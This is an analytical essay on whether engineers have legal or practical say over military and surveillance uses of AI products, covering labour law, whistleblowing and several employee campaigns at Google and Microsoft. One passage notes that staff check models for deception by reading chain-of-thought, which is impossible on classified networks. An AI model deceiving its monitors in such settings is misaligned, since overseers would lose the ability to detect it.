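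In Britain, the Patents Act 1977 gives employers the inventions that staff make as part of their normal duties. An inventor can claim a fair share of the proceeds if the patent brings the employer "outstanding benefit". Ian Shanks, who invented a glucose-testing device while working for Unilever in 1982, won £2 million in 2019 after a 13-year case. Unilever had made about £24 million from the patents. The award paid Shanks for the value of the invention but gave him no say in who could use it. Engineers who want such a say have to get it by contract, individually or through a union.

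### What American companies must negotiate

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 requires American employers to bargain with a recognised union over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". The two sides may discuss other subjects, but neither can hold up an agreement over them. Two Supreme Court cases suggest whether an employer would have to bargain over a contract with an army.

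In *Fibreboard* (1964), a company had replaced its maintenance workers with a contractor's staff, who did the same work in the same plant. The Court held that the company should have bargained first. Justice Potter Stewart agreed but wrote separately to limit the ruling. He thought employers should not have to bargain over decisions "at the core of entrepreneurial control", such as those about product design and sales, even when they affect jobs.

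The Court moved towards Stewart's view in *First National Maintenance* (1981). A cleaning company had ended its contract with a nursing home in a dispute over fees and dismissed the 35 or so employees it had working there. Their union wanted to bargain over the decision. The Court divided management decisions into three groups. Some, such as the choice and design of products, hardly affect the employment relationship. Others, such as work rules, are almost entirely about that relationship. The third group consists of decisions that eliminate jobs but are based on whether the business is profitable. The Court put the nursing home decision in this group, where employers must bargain only if the benefit to labour relations outweighs the burden on the business. It held that the company had to bargain over the effects on its workers, but not over the decision to end the contract.

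If a company need not bargain over dropping a customer when 35 people lose their jobs as a result, it almost certainly need not bargain over taking on a customer that some of its engineers dislike. A union at Microsoft could not have forced the company to negotiate over bidding for the Pentagon's JEDI contract. It would have had a better chance of forcing negotiations over the effects on staff, such as who has to move to the project or apply for a security clearance. A rule that lets engineers decline military assignments looks more like a work rule than a choice of product, so a company might have to bargain over it, though an employer could reply that the rule would determine which products it can staff.

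### Protests about a customer

American employees do not need a union to protest together. The 1935 act protects their joint action for "mutual aid or protection", and the Supreme Court read those words broadly in *Eastex* (1978). A paper company in Texas had stopped its workers from distributing a union newsletter that criticised a presidential veto of a higher minimum wage and opposed a change to the state constitution. The Court ruled for the workers, although their employer controlled neither matter. It added that the link between an action and employees' interests can become too weak for the law to protect the action.

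Complaints about the product have had less success. In 1949, technicians at a North Carolina television station were in dispute over a new contract and handed out leaflets that attacked the station's programmes but did not mention the dispute. The station dismissed them, and in 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissals as a response to disloyalty. Engineers who publicly criticise a product's purpose without mentioning their own working conditions also risk lawful dismissal.

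These rulings give workers a reason to describe a moral objection as a complaint about their jobs. Claims over the product are the most common in Nedzhvetskaya and Tan's list of AI disputes, but under *Eastex* workers are much safer if they say they are harmed themselves. They may not be protected if they petition against a contract because it will kill civilians, but a complaint that the company conceals what its staff are working on, or punishes those who ask, has a clearer link to their employment.

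The test matters for the Google employees who protested against Project Nimbus, the company's cloud contract with Israel. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins at its offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, saying that protesters had disrupted work. The dismissed employees complained to the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, that Google had punished them for a peaceful protest connected to their working conditions. To win such a case, employees have to show that the connection is close enough and that they did not lose the act's protection by the way they protested. A sit-in is riskier than a petition on the second point, because the Supreme Court held in 1939 that workers who occupy their employer's property can lose that protection.

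Some former Google employees also sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against discrimination at work. They alleged that Google had punished them for protesting against its business with Israel and against what they saw as discrimination towards Palestinian, Arab and Muslim colleagues. Bloomberg Government's *Google Must Defend Pro-Palestinian Workers' Retaliation Claim* (2025) reports that Judge Beth Labson Freeman dismissed their claims under state law but allowed the retaliation claim to continue because its facts needed to be developed further. Title VII protects people who oppose discrimination in employment, so the retaliation claim depends mainly on their protest against the treatment of colleagues. A colleague who joined the same protest only because of what the Israeli army might do with the software would have a much weaker claim.

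### The union campaign at Google DeepMind

British staff at Google DeepMind have tried to gain a say through a union. In May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at its London offices voted by 98 per cent to ask for recognition, which would oblige the company to bargain with the CWU and another union, Unite. According to the CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026), the campaign grew out of concern that the company had abandoned its commitment not to develop weapons or surveillance tools. The staff want an end to military uses of their work, an independent ethics body, and a right to refuse projects on moral grounds. Only union members were included in the vote, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that there had been "no vote to unionize" at that stage.

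Computer Weekly reported that the unions gave management ten working days to agree to recognition before they would start a legal process to force it. Google refused on 19 May but offered talks through Acas, the public conciliation service. A spokesperson quoted in Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) described the request as one "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday", which leaves out all the issues that had made the campaign newsworthy.

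Pay, hours and holidays are the only subjects on which the law can make a British employer bargain. The talks produced no agreement, and on 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the tribunal that can order an employer to recognise a union. The committee's guide for applications from 30 October 2026, *Statutory Recognition*, confirms that such an order covers these three subjects. Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*, from a campaign covering the whole of Google's British workforce, asks for bargaining only on those subjects.

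The unions have a better chance of winning recognition than they would have had a year earlier. At least 10 per cent of the workers in the proposed group must belong to the union, or 120 people in a group of 1,200. If more than half belong, the committee may order recognition without a ballot. Otherwise it holds one. According to *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025*, since 6 April 2026 the union has needed only a majority of the votes cast. Before then it also needed the support of 40 per cent of the whole group, or 480 of the 1,200. Now, if 500 people vote, 251 votes are enough. A union that loses must wait three years to apply again for the same group.

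Unions can also reach potential members more easily. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google has agreed to let a third union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices, after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces.

On 1 December, Steinhorn reported that the staff had not yet voted but would soon. Employees told Steinhorn that management was now arguing that they could negotiate over holidays, pay and hours but not over which contracts and technologies they work on. Management is right about what the committee can impose. If the two sides cannot agree on how to bargain after recognition, the committee sets a procedure that either side can enforce, but it covers only those three subjects.

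The argument is wrong if it means that the company *cannot* bargain over anything else. Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm that advises employers, notes that a voluntary agreement may also cover discipline and the "allocation of work or duties". The latter could easily include a right to refuse projects, and Google could agree to that at any time. Such agreements are usually binding "in honour only", so the union could not sue if the company broke one. But a term can become part of each employee's contract, and an engineer could then enforce it in court.

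Recognition would also let a union ask for information it needs for bargaining, and the committee can order the employer to supply it. But a union that bargains only over pay would struggle to show that it needs a list of military customers. Employers may also withhold information if disclosing it would harm national security or seriously damage the business.

### Whether staff could strike over military work

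A union can still put pressure on an employer over subjects on which it cannot compel bargaining. Under British law, a strike breaches the strikers' contracts, and the employer can sue a union for organising one unless the strike furthers a *trade dispute*. The Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992 defines this as a dispute between workers and their employer that relates wholly or mainly to the same subjects that a voluntary agreement may cover. These include terms of employment and the allocation of work, so the list is much longer than pay, hours and holidays.

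The courts have considered a threatened strike over who receives the product. In 1977, BBC staff threatened to stop the broadcast of football's FA Cup final to South Africa in protest against apartheid. The Court of Appeal ruled that this was not a trade dispute and ordered the union not to go ahead. But Lord Denning, the senior judge, suggested that the staff could have first asked for a contract term letting them opt out of broadcasts to South Africa. If the BBC had refused, they would have had a dispute about terms of employment.

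Lord Denning's suggestion would let a union turn almost any political demand into a contract term. Another judge, Lord Cross, warned in a 1982 shipping case that this would not work if the demand in reality had nothing to do with employment. A right to refuse seems to pass that test, because it concerns what an employee has to do. In 2003 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that teachers who refused to teach a disruptive pupil were in a trade dispute, because they disagreed with the school about whether they had to teach him. The table applies these rules to the DeepMind demands and, for comparison, to a demand about pay.

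| Demand | Can the committee make Google bargain over it? | Could Google agree to it? | Could it support a lawful strike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher pay | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A right to refuse projects | No | Yes | Probably |
| An independent ethics body | No | Yes | Doubtful, unless it mainly deals with employees' own duties |
| An end to military uses | No | Yes | Probably not |

No court has ruled on these demands, and a judge might look beyond their wording. If staff asked for a right to refuse while their leaflets said the aim was to end the company's military business, Google could argue that the dispute was mainly about that business. Sofia Liguori, who took part in the campaign before resigning from DeepMind, told Steinhorn that AI companies could not withstand a strike because their systems need continuous maintenance, but that a strike was not close.

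### Refusing as an individual

An engineer without a union has to rely on narrower rights. California law bars employers from punishing an employee for refusing to take part in illegal activity. The targeting engineer in the earlier example could use that rule if the sale to the army were illegal, but many of the sales that engineers object to are legal.

Religious objectors have more protection. Eddie Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness, made sheet steel at an Indiana foundry until his employer closed that department and moved him to one that made tank turrets. All the other departments made weapons too, so he resigned, and the state refused him unemployment benefits. The state's courts thought his position inconsistent because he had said he could in good conscience help produce steel that might later go into weapons. The Supreme Court ruled for him in 1981, holding that judges could not call the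 line he had drawn unreasonable. The ruling entitled him to unemployment benefits but did not require his employer to give him work unrelated to weapons.

Title VII requires American employers to accommodate an employee's religious practice unless doing so would substantially burden the business. In 2023 the Supreme Court made that standard harder for employers to meet. Federal guidelines extend the protection to moral beliefs held as strongly as religious ones. A lifelong pacifist could therefore ask to move off a military project, and a large company with many openings would find it hard to show that the move was a substantial burden. An engineer who objects to one war or one government has a weaker case, because an employer can call the objection political.

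In Britain the Equality Act of 2010 protects philosophical beliefs as well as religious ones. An employment appeal tribunal held in 2009 that a belief in the moral importance of man-made climate change could qualify, but it distinguished beliefs from opinions based on the information currently available. That distinction causes difficulty for engineers, because "no one should help to kill civilians" sounds like a belief, but "this army will use our software to kill civilians" is closer to an opinion about the facts.

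The main American code of engineering ethics, which puts public safety first, tells engineers to notify their employer and any appropriate authority if someone overrules their judgment in a way that endangers life or property. A professional society can expel members who ignore its code, but it cannot make a company keep an engineer who has reported a danger as the code requires.

A professional code of ethics can help an employee in court, though seldom enough to save a job. In 1975 Grace Pierce, a doctor at the American company Ortho Pharmaceutical, refused to continue work on a liquid medicine for diarrhoea because it contained a large amount of saccharin, which some researchers suspected of causing cancer. She cited the Hippocratic oath. The New Jersey Supreme Court held in 1980 that an employer may not dismiss someone in breach of a clear mandate of public policy, and that a professional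 code can sometimes express such a mandate. It still ruled against Pierce, because the oath was not clear about saccharin, the company still needed the regulator's permission to test the drug on people, and the court feared chaos if one researcher's conscience could decide whether a project continued.

The last reason is a stronger argument against giving employees a veto than against Pierce, who had only stopped doing her own part. But the Hippocratic oath was too vague to protect a doctor's objection to an ingredient, so the word "welfare" in an engineering code is very unlikely to protect an engineer who objects to a customer.

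### Reporting dangers and criticising the company

Legislators have been more willing to protect people who report a danger than people who refuse to contribute to one. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models that took effect in January 2026, bans retaliation against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what the company has done in response.

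SB 53 covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which excludes most engineers who build the models. Its definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out lawful activity by the federal government. The law therefore does not protect an engineer who thinks a Pentagon contract is legal but wrong. California's general whistleblower law covers all employees, but only for reports that somebody has broken the law or that working conditions are unsafe.

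The European Union's AI Act has a similar gap. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the act. The directive bans retaliation and requires an employer that dismisses someone after a report to show that it had another reason. But the act does not apply to AI systems supplied exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

British law covers more subjects. It protects workers who disclose information that they reasonably believe tends to show a crime, a danger to health and safety, or a breach of a legal obligation, if they also reasonably believe the disclosure is in the public interest. The protection can apply even if the wrong takes place abroad or the worker turns out to be mistaken. A former DeepMind engineer is now testing how far it extends. According to Computer Weekly's *Google AI engineer claims dismissal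 for opposing tech sales to Israel*, Google's human resources staff discouraged the engineer from criticising the change to the company's AI principles or linking the company to Israel's conduct in Gaza. Google dismissed the engineer in September 2025, after they continued to distribute flyers and posters to colleagues.

Foxglove's *Google facing court for retaliation against Gaza whistleblower* (2026) describes the engineer's claim for unfair dismissal, whistleblowing detriment and discrimination on grounds of belief. The engineer says they were alerting colleagues and managers to Google's failure to meet a legal obligation to prevent genocide, and that they believe no one should be complicit in war crimes. This is an ingenious way to bring a product's use within employment law, because it turns a moral objection into a report of lawbreaking. But Google can dispute that a company has a duty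 to prevent genocide, since the 1948 convention places that duty on states, and a flyer that condemns a contract may express an opinion without disclosing any information.

The difference between opinion and information also matters for staff who want to speak publicly. DeepMind researchers' contracts have contained a clause that bars them for life from sharing negative opinions about the company. Liguori, who published the contract, found no clause as restrictive at any other leading AI laboratory. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), the company says it does not apply the restriction to former employees and has changed the contracts of new staff. Researchers want the old contracts amended too, and Steinhorn reports that the company is considering this. Wilkins's *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (2026) describes growing frustration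 with the restrictions among the London staff.

British law voids any contract term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, so the clause could not stop someone from properly reporting a crime. It could still discourage an engineer from telling a newspaper that a lawful contract is shameful. Engineers who object to a product's purpose usually want to say something like that.

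### Which forms of say the law secures

None of these rights depends on having made the product. An accountant who belongs to the union or reports a crime has the same protection as the engineer who wrote the code, and SB 53 covers employees who are responsible for assessing risk. The table shows what employees can get without the company's consent.

| Form of say | United States | United Kingdom |
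|---|---|---|
| Being told the use | No general right | Some news of the company's plans, if enough staff ask for formal consultation |
| Being heard | Protection for joint protests linked to working conditions and for some reports of danger or illegality | Protection for whistleblowers, and consultation on major changes to how staff work |
| Refusing one's own part | Mainly for religious or similar moral objectors, and for illegal work | Possibly for people with a protected belief |
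| Vetoing the use | No | No |
| Sharing in the decision | No | No |

The British right to consultation comes from regulations made in 2004. Engineers seem to have made little use of it in disputes over products. In a company of 1,200 people, 24 employees can ask for a formal consultation arrangement. If the company will not negotiate one, default rules require it to tell elected representatives about the recent and probable development of its activities. A move into military work could well count as this. The company may withhold details if disclosing them would seriously harm it, and it does not have to follow the representatives' advice.

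In the United States, employees who gain a real share in management decisions can lose legal rights. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 does not protect managers, and in 1980 the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that professors at Yeshiva University in New York were managers because they controlled academic policy. The Court explained that, in industrial terms, they decided what to produce, on what terms to offer it, and "the customers who will be served". American engineers who won that much control over their company's products might therefore lose their legal right to bargain as a union.

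## What happened when engineers pressed the claim

The law gives engineers almost no say over who uses their products, so those who want one have to persuade their managers or put pressure on them. This has sometimes worked. Google gave up a military contract in 2018 after thousands of its employees objected, and Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli intelligence unit in 2025. Other campaigns failed despite skilled supporters and plenty of publicity. One of the most ambitious took place in the British aircraft industry in the 1970s.

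### The Lucas Aerospace plan

Lucas Aerospace made components and control systems for aircraft, and about half of its work was military. By the early 1970s it was cutting jobs. Shop stewards, the workplace representatives elected by union members, formed a committee that covered all the company's sites and included manual workers and design engineers. In 1974 they met Tony Benn, the industry minister, who suggested that they draw up their own plan for the company.

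The stewards wrote to about 180 outside experts and institutions for ideas, but only a few replied. They then asked their own members what each site's skills and machinery could produce and what the company ought to make. In January 1976 they published a plan for about 150 products, including heat pumps, wind turbines, kidney machines, a hybrid engine for cars, and a vehicle that could run on both roads and rails.

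The stewards wanted to help decide what the company made. They argued that their jobs were at risk, that they knew what the factories could do, and that their skills should serve social needs. They did not base their claim on having made the company's existing products, and fitters had the same part in the plan as designers. Their approach also offered a way to develop useful products, which a veto on harmful ones does not.

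Management rejected the plan within months. It said Lucas would keep to its existing business, and it would not negotiate with a committee it did not recognise for bargaining. Benn had moved to another ministry in 1975, and national union officials gave the stewards little help. The campaign may have delayed some redundancies, but the company never adopted the plan. In 1981 it dismissed Mike Cooley, a design engineer who had helped lead the campaign.

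Heat pumps, wind turbines and hybrid cars have since become large industries, so the stewards were right that these products had a future. Lucas might still have lost a lot of money by making them in 1976.

### Project Maven

Google's employees asked for less in 2018 and had more bargaining power. About 4,000 of them signed a petition against Project Maven, in which Google's AI analysed drone footage for the Pentagon. They asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and promise that Google would never build technology for war. These requests amounted to a veto over one use of their work and a rule against similar uses in future.

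The signatories wrote that "we cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties". This is close to engineers' claim to a say over what they build, but most of the signatories had not worked on Maven. They probably meant the company's responsibility as much as their own.

Managers at first defended the project as small and non-offensive, and about a dozen employees resigned. In June Google said it would let the contract lapse the following March. It then published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose was to injure people and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Google said it would keep working with armed forces in other areas. The employees got their own company out of Maven, but the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors.

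Nine Google engineers went further than signing a petition and refused to build an "air gap", according to a Bloomberg report that June. This security feature physically separates a customer's computers from other networks, and Google needed it to win sensitive military work. Google postponed the feature, but EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that by May 2025 the company was offering an air-gapped system authorised for secret Pentagon work. The engineers had delayed the feature, perhaps by years, before other people built it.

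The pledge on weapons and surveillance did not last either. Google removed it in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, and a colleague announced the update, citing global competition in AI as a reason for companies and governments to work together on national security. The new principles call for human oversight and respect for international law. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist who later resigned, objects that the company now only has to judge that a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms. Turner (2026), in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, argues that a principle has to be a commitment made in advance, so that nobody can talk themselves out of it when the benefits look large.

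Google's employees had obtained a rule but no say in whether to keep it. The company had adopted the rule without asking them and could remove it the same way in 2025.

### A headset for soldiers

In November 2018 Microsoft won a $479 million contract to adapt its HoloLens headset for the US Army. The headset lays computer images over the wearer's view, and the army wanted it to help soldiers find and fight an enemy faster. In February 2019 a group of employees published a letter to Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Brad Smith, the president. They asked Microsoft to cancel the contract, stop developing weapons, and appoint an outside ethics board with the power to enforce a public policy on the use of its products. They wrote that they had not joined the company to develop weapons, and "we demand a say in how our work is used".

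These employees stated their claim over the product more directly than any other group in these cases. They pointed out that many engineers had worked on HoloLens before the army contract existed, expecting architects and surgeons to use it. Those engineers could refuse further work on it, but they had already made much of what the army wanted. In the letter, the employees also criticised Smith's offer to transfer those who objected to military work, arguing that people cannot tell when to ask for a transfer if they do not know how the company will use their work.

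Nadella replied in a television interview a few days later and defended the sale. He said Microsoft was "not going to withhold technology from institutions that we have elected in democracies", and that it would keep talking to its employees.

In 2021 the army agreed to buy headsets worth up to $22 billion over ten years. Soldiers who tested them reported headaches, eyestrain and nausea, and Congress cut the programme's funding. In 2025 Microsoft handed the programme to Anduril, a defence company. The soldiers' complaints about how well the headset worked seem to have done more to end Microsoft's leading role than the employees' objection to its purpose, although Microsoft was also leaving the headset business for commercial reasons.

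### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft employees had more success with a product that their company was already supplying. The group No Azure for Apartheid wanted Microsoft to end all its contracts with the Israeli military, which used the company's cloud service, Azure. Its members argued that their work made them complicit in the killing of civilians in Gaza. Microsoft dismissed two employees in October 2024 after they organised a vigil for Palestinians at its headquarters, and it dismissed others in 2025 for interrupting company events. In May 2025 the company announced that a review had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but it admitted that it could not see how customers used software on their own computers.

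On 6 August 2025 the *Guardian*, working with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call, reported that the Israeli intelligence agency Unit 8200 was using Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, to store recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft hired an outside law firm to investigate. Later that month protesters camped at the company's headquarters and occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith, and Microsoft fired four employees over the protests.

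On 25 September Smith told staff that Microsoft had disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said the company did not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and that its records supported parts of the *Guardian*'s report. He also credited the newspaper with information that Microsoft could not have obtained without looking at a customer's private data. Microsoft continued other work for the ministry, so the protesters got only part of what they wanted.

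The timing suggests that the report had more effect than the protests. Employees had protested for well over a year without getting Microsoft to end any service, while the company acted seven weeks after the report appeared. But the journalists relied partly on leaked company documents and on people inside Microsoft. Although those people had no formal say in the decision, they gave outsiders the facts that made it hard for the company not to act.

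Microsoft's terms of service also helped. They already banned mass surveillance of civilians, so the company could present the withdrawal as enforcing a contract without taking a position on the war. Google had weakened its own rules by the time its employees faced a similar dispute.

### Google's agreement with the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let it use them for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk and ordered the armed forces to stop using its products. OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms.

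Turner spent about two months trying to stop Google from accepting them too. He had first become concerned about Google's sale of cloud services to American immigration agencies, after federal agents shot two people dead in January. In February he organised a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and about 250 people signed it in a day or two. He chose Dean because he thought Google could ignore the departure of a hundred ordinary engineers but not that of a few people it could hardly replace. Dean had also signed a public pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons.

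In March Turner drafted a 25-page proposal for contract terms and a body to review government contracts. Dean, as chief scientist, would appoint its members. Google's cloud division would have two of the seven seats, and the body could delay a contract by at most ten days. Executives could override its advice, but an annual report to the company's AI staff would have to mention the override. The proposal would give employees a way to be heard and some protection against being quietly ignored, but no veto.

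Dean did not take up the idea of leading the review body. Hassabis told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. One of them referred Turner to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but told him he would not hear back for months, and by then Google had signed.

On 27 April more than 600 employees published a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified military work. The signatories included 20 directors and vice-presidents, according to The Next Web's *In 2018, 4,000 Google employees killed a Pentagon contract*. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that Google signed the agreement within hours. Turner did not think Google should refuse all classified work, but he had signed the letter because he preferred a blanket refusal to no limit at all.

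The agreement lets the Pentagon use Google's Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. One clause states that the models "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States, or for autonomous weapons that people do not properly supervise, and that neither is an intended use. Legal experts told Fortune's Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that this wording did not oblige the Pentagon to respect the limits. One of them, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, read the terms as requiring Google to remove any technical safeguard that blocked a lawful use. Google also cannot monitor how the military uses the models on an air-gapped network.

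Google told its staff that it "proudly" works with the American military. *A Google Director Quit Over the Company's Pentagon AI Deal* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying the company remained committed to the consensus that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Google later told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts against its AI principles and gives employees ways to raise concerns.

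One of those internal ethics reviews did lead Google to withdraw from a $100 million competition to develop drone swarms, at about the time it signed the Pentagon agreement. The company was evidently willing to turn down some military work, but it kept that decision for itself.

### Why people resigned

Several employees left over the agreement. René Mayrhofer, director of platform security for Google's Android operating system, announced his resignation in June. In July, Turner published an essay about his departure. The AI researcher Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, the engineer who had worked on electricity grids, resigned in October. In their statements, they gave four main kinds of reason, and some gave more than one.

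Attachment to the product was the least prominent. A DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan anonymously came closest to expressing it, describing a long-standing pride in "doing AI for good" and a fear that "the things I've pushed to improve" might now harm people. Mayrhofer (2026), in *Why I'm Forced to Say Farewell*, wrote warmly about Android and recalled studying its security for years before he joined Google. But the Pentagon agreement concerned Gemini, and leaving meant giving up his work on Android, so his attachment was a reason to stay.

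Liguori and Turner both gave complicity as a reason. Liguori told Biddle that she could not keep working for a company that was going to help kill people. She stopped work the day after Google announced the agreement, using sick leave and holiday until she resigned. In her resignation letter she also made the broader objection that racing to deploy AI agents in today's society would do more harm than good. Turner argued that people who keep improving an AI model for an army that wants autonomous weapons are supporting those weapons, even if they never learn how the army uses the model. He wrote that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility". Lepora and Goodin would agree, since they do not accept culpable ignorance as an excuse.

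Turner also argued from technical knowledge. AI companies check models for deception partly by reading the *chain of thought*, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Google's staff cannot do this on a classified network, and Turner doubts that the military will have people trained to do it. Even someone who supports the Pentagon's wars could share this objection, which resembles the one that computer scientists made to the "Star Wars" missile defence in 1986.

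Kirsch said in April that he was "incredibly ashamed" of the agreement. When he resigned, he told the BBC that Google's governance and oversight were not meaningful or sufficient for the safe use of AI in military and classified settings. Turner agreed, and criticised Hassabis for relying on having a say in decisions instead of on binding rules. Hassabis had once tried and failed to give DeepMind a partly independent board. According to Turner, Hassabis came to believe that such a board "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch". Turner replied that executives face the same pressure, with less transparency and more to lose.

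People gave these reasons in public after they had decided to leave, and they may have chosen the ones most likely to persuade colleagues. Even so, the reasons do not fit the argument that engineers become attached to a product by making it and then claim control over it. Turner's campaign began with a cloud service he had not built, and like Liguori he was concerned about what the whole company was doing.

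The resignations did not change the agreement, but they may have affected what former staff can say about Google. Breese credits Liguori with helping to force the company to lift its restrictions.

### Asking the government to act

*AI company employees petition US government for regulation* (Washenko, 2026) reports that in July 2026 about a thousand employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed a letter asking the US government to regulate AI. They asked a public authority to make the decision rather than asking their managers to share it.

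This approach avoids the objection that nobody elected the engineers, since the signatories claim only to know something lawmakers should hear, as Franck's group did in 1945. It also reduces the disadvantage to a company that holds back alone, because a law binds its competitors too.

If a contract lets the Pentagon use a model for any lawful purpose, Congress can narrow what the contract permits by outlawing some of those uses. The experts Nolan interviewed said that agencies can legally buy people's data from brokers and analyse it with AI, which can amount to mass surveillance. A law against that would restrict the Pentagon in a way that Google's wording does not.

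But the government is also the customer, and it had just punished a company for insisting on limits. Turner did not expect much from Congress either. Engineers who want a rule within weeks, before a company signs a contract, may find that only their managers can act quickly enough.

### Testing the explanations

The table compares the five cases on four things that people often think help a campaign to succeed.

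| Case | Scarce skills | Before signature | Wide publicity | Outside allies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucas Aerospace, 1976 | Skilled, but facing job cuts | No single contract at issue | Yes | A minister, who soon moved post | Rejected |
| Project Maven, 2018 | Yes | No, but before renewal | Yes | Academics | Contract lapsed; pledge lasted until 2025 |
| HoloLens, 2019 | Probably | No | Yes | Few | Rejected |
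| Microsoft and Israel, 2025 | Some | No | Yes, with new evidence | Journalists | Some services withdrawn |
| Google and the Pentagon, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Legal experts | Rejected |

How easily a company can leave a contract may matter more than how early its employees object. Objecting before the company signs does not seem to be enough. Google's employees did so in 2026 and failed, as did the Microsoft employees who opposed the JEDI bid. Both partial successes came while a contract was running. The Maven contract was due to end, so Google could leave without breaking any promise to the Pentagon, and Microsoft could say that its Israeli customer had broken the terms of service.

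Publicity alone cannot explain the results either, because all five campaigns received it. In the Israeli case, the press revealed a use of the product that the company had missed in its own review. Most coverage of the other disputes mainly reported that employees were unhappy, which managers already knew.

The evidence on scarce skills is less clear. Laura Nolan, a former Google employee who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened employees' leverage since 2018, and that Google had closed the internal social network and many of the mailing lists they used to organise. About 4,000 people signed the 2018 petition. About 1,000 eventually signed the 2026 letter, when the workforce was roughly twice as large, so the share who signed fell by about seven-eighths. However, some employees had not heard of the letter, and others may have been afraid to sign it.

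Turner's plan depended on a few people Google could hardly replace, and nobody outside the company knows whether any of them threatened to leave before Google signed the Pentagon agreement. Turner infers that Dean did not, because the agreement contained no binding concessions. This is a guess, since Pichai might have refused concessions even if Dean had threatened to leave. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that several top researchers left for competitors and that Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August. Dean also left that month, but no public evidence connects his departure with the agreement. The 2026 case does not show whether companies give way to threats from their most valuable staff, though they may well do so.

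How much business a company would lose by giving way may be a better explanation. The Next Web argues that Google could afford to drop Maven because its business did not depend on military contracts. A manager told employees that the contract was worth $9 million, less than 0.01 per cent of Alphabet's 2017 revenue. By 2026 the market for classified AI was worth tens of billions of dollars, and Google had seen how the Pentagon treated Anthropic. Widder and colleagues likewise found that objections tended to be less successful when they threatened more of the business.

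A company that gives way to its engineers can lose more than the value of the contract. Leaked emails showed that Google's sales staff hoped Maven would eventually bring in $250 million a year, about as much as Microsoft's HoloLens contract was worth annually at first, but only Google gave way. Microsoft already sold a great deal to the Pentagon and had publicly promised to keep doing so. Cancelling one contract could have damaged that whole relationship, while Google had less to lose in 2018.

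Outside allies can change this calculation by making it harder to continue. Employees protested against OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, and customers boycotted the company. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior employee, resigned, saying limits on surveillance and lethal autonomy "deserved more deliberation than they got". OpenAI replied that its agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. Google's agreement attracted less public attention, although legal experts thought its terms were weaker.

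The 2018 protest may also have had a delayed effect on the Pentagon's view of Google. Turner quotes a *New York Times* report from March 2026 that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven. They were also worried because some of its researchers, including Dean, had signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic. If the report is right, the protest still made Google look like a less dependable supplier eight years later, though not by enough to prevent the agreement.

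Five cases are too few to separate these explanations. Between 2018 and 2026 Google's rules, labour market, competitors and customer all changed, so nobody can tell which change made the difference.

### Objections that nobody recorded

All these disputes became public, but many others never do. In May 2024 about 200 DeepMind employees, roughly 5 per cent of the staff, signed a letter urging Google to drop its military contracts. The press first reported the letter more than three months later, in late August, according to GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind*. If nobody had told TIME about it, the public would not know of it, as is presumably the case with smaller protests.

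Private objections can succeed as well as fail, so leaving them out could bias the record in either direction. Suppose employees at a company raise 100 objections in a year, 10 become public, and managers accept one of those 10. Someone who counted news reports would find a success rate of 10 per cent. If managers also accepted 18 of the 90 private objections, the true rate would be 19 per cent, but if they accepted only 4, it would be 5 per cent.

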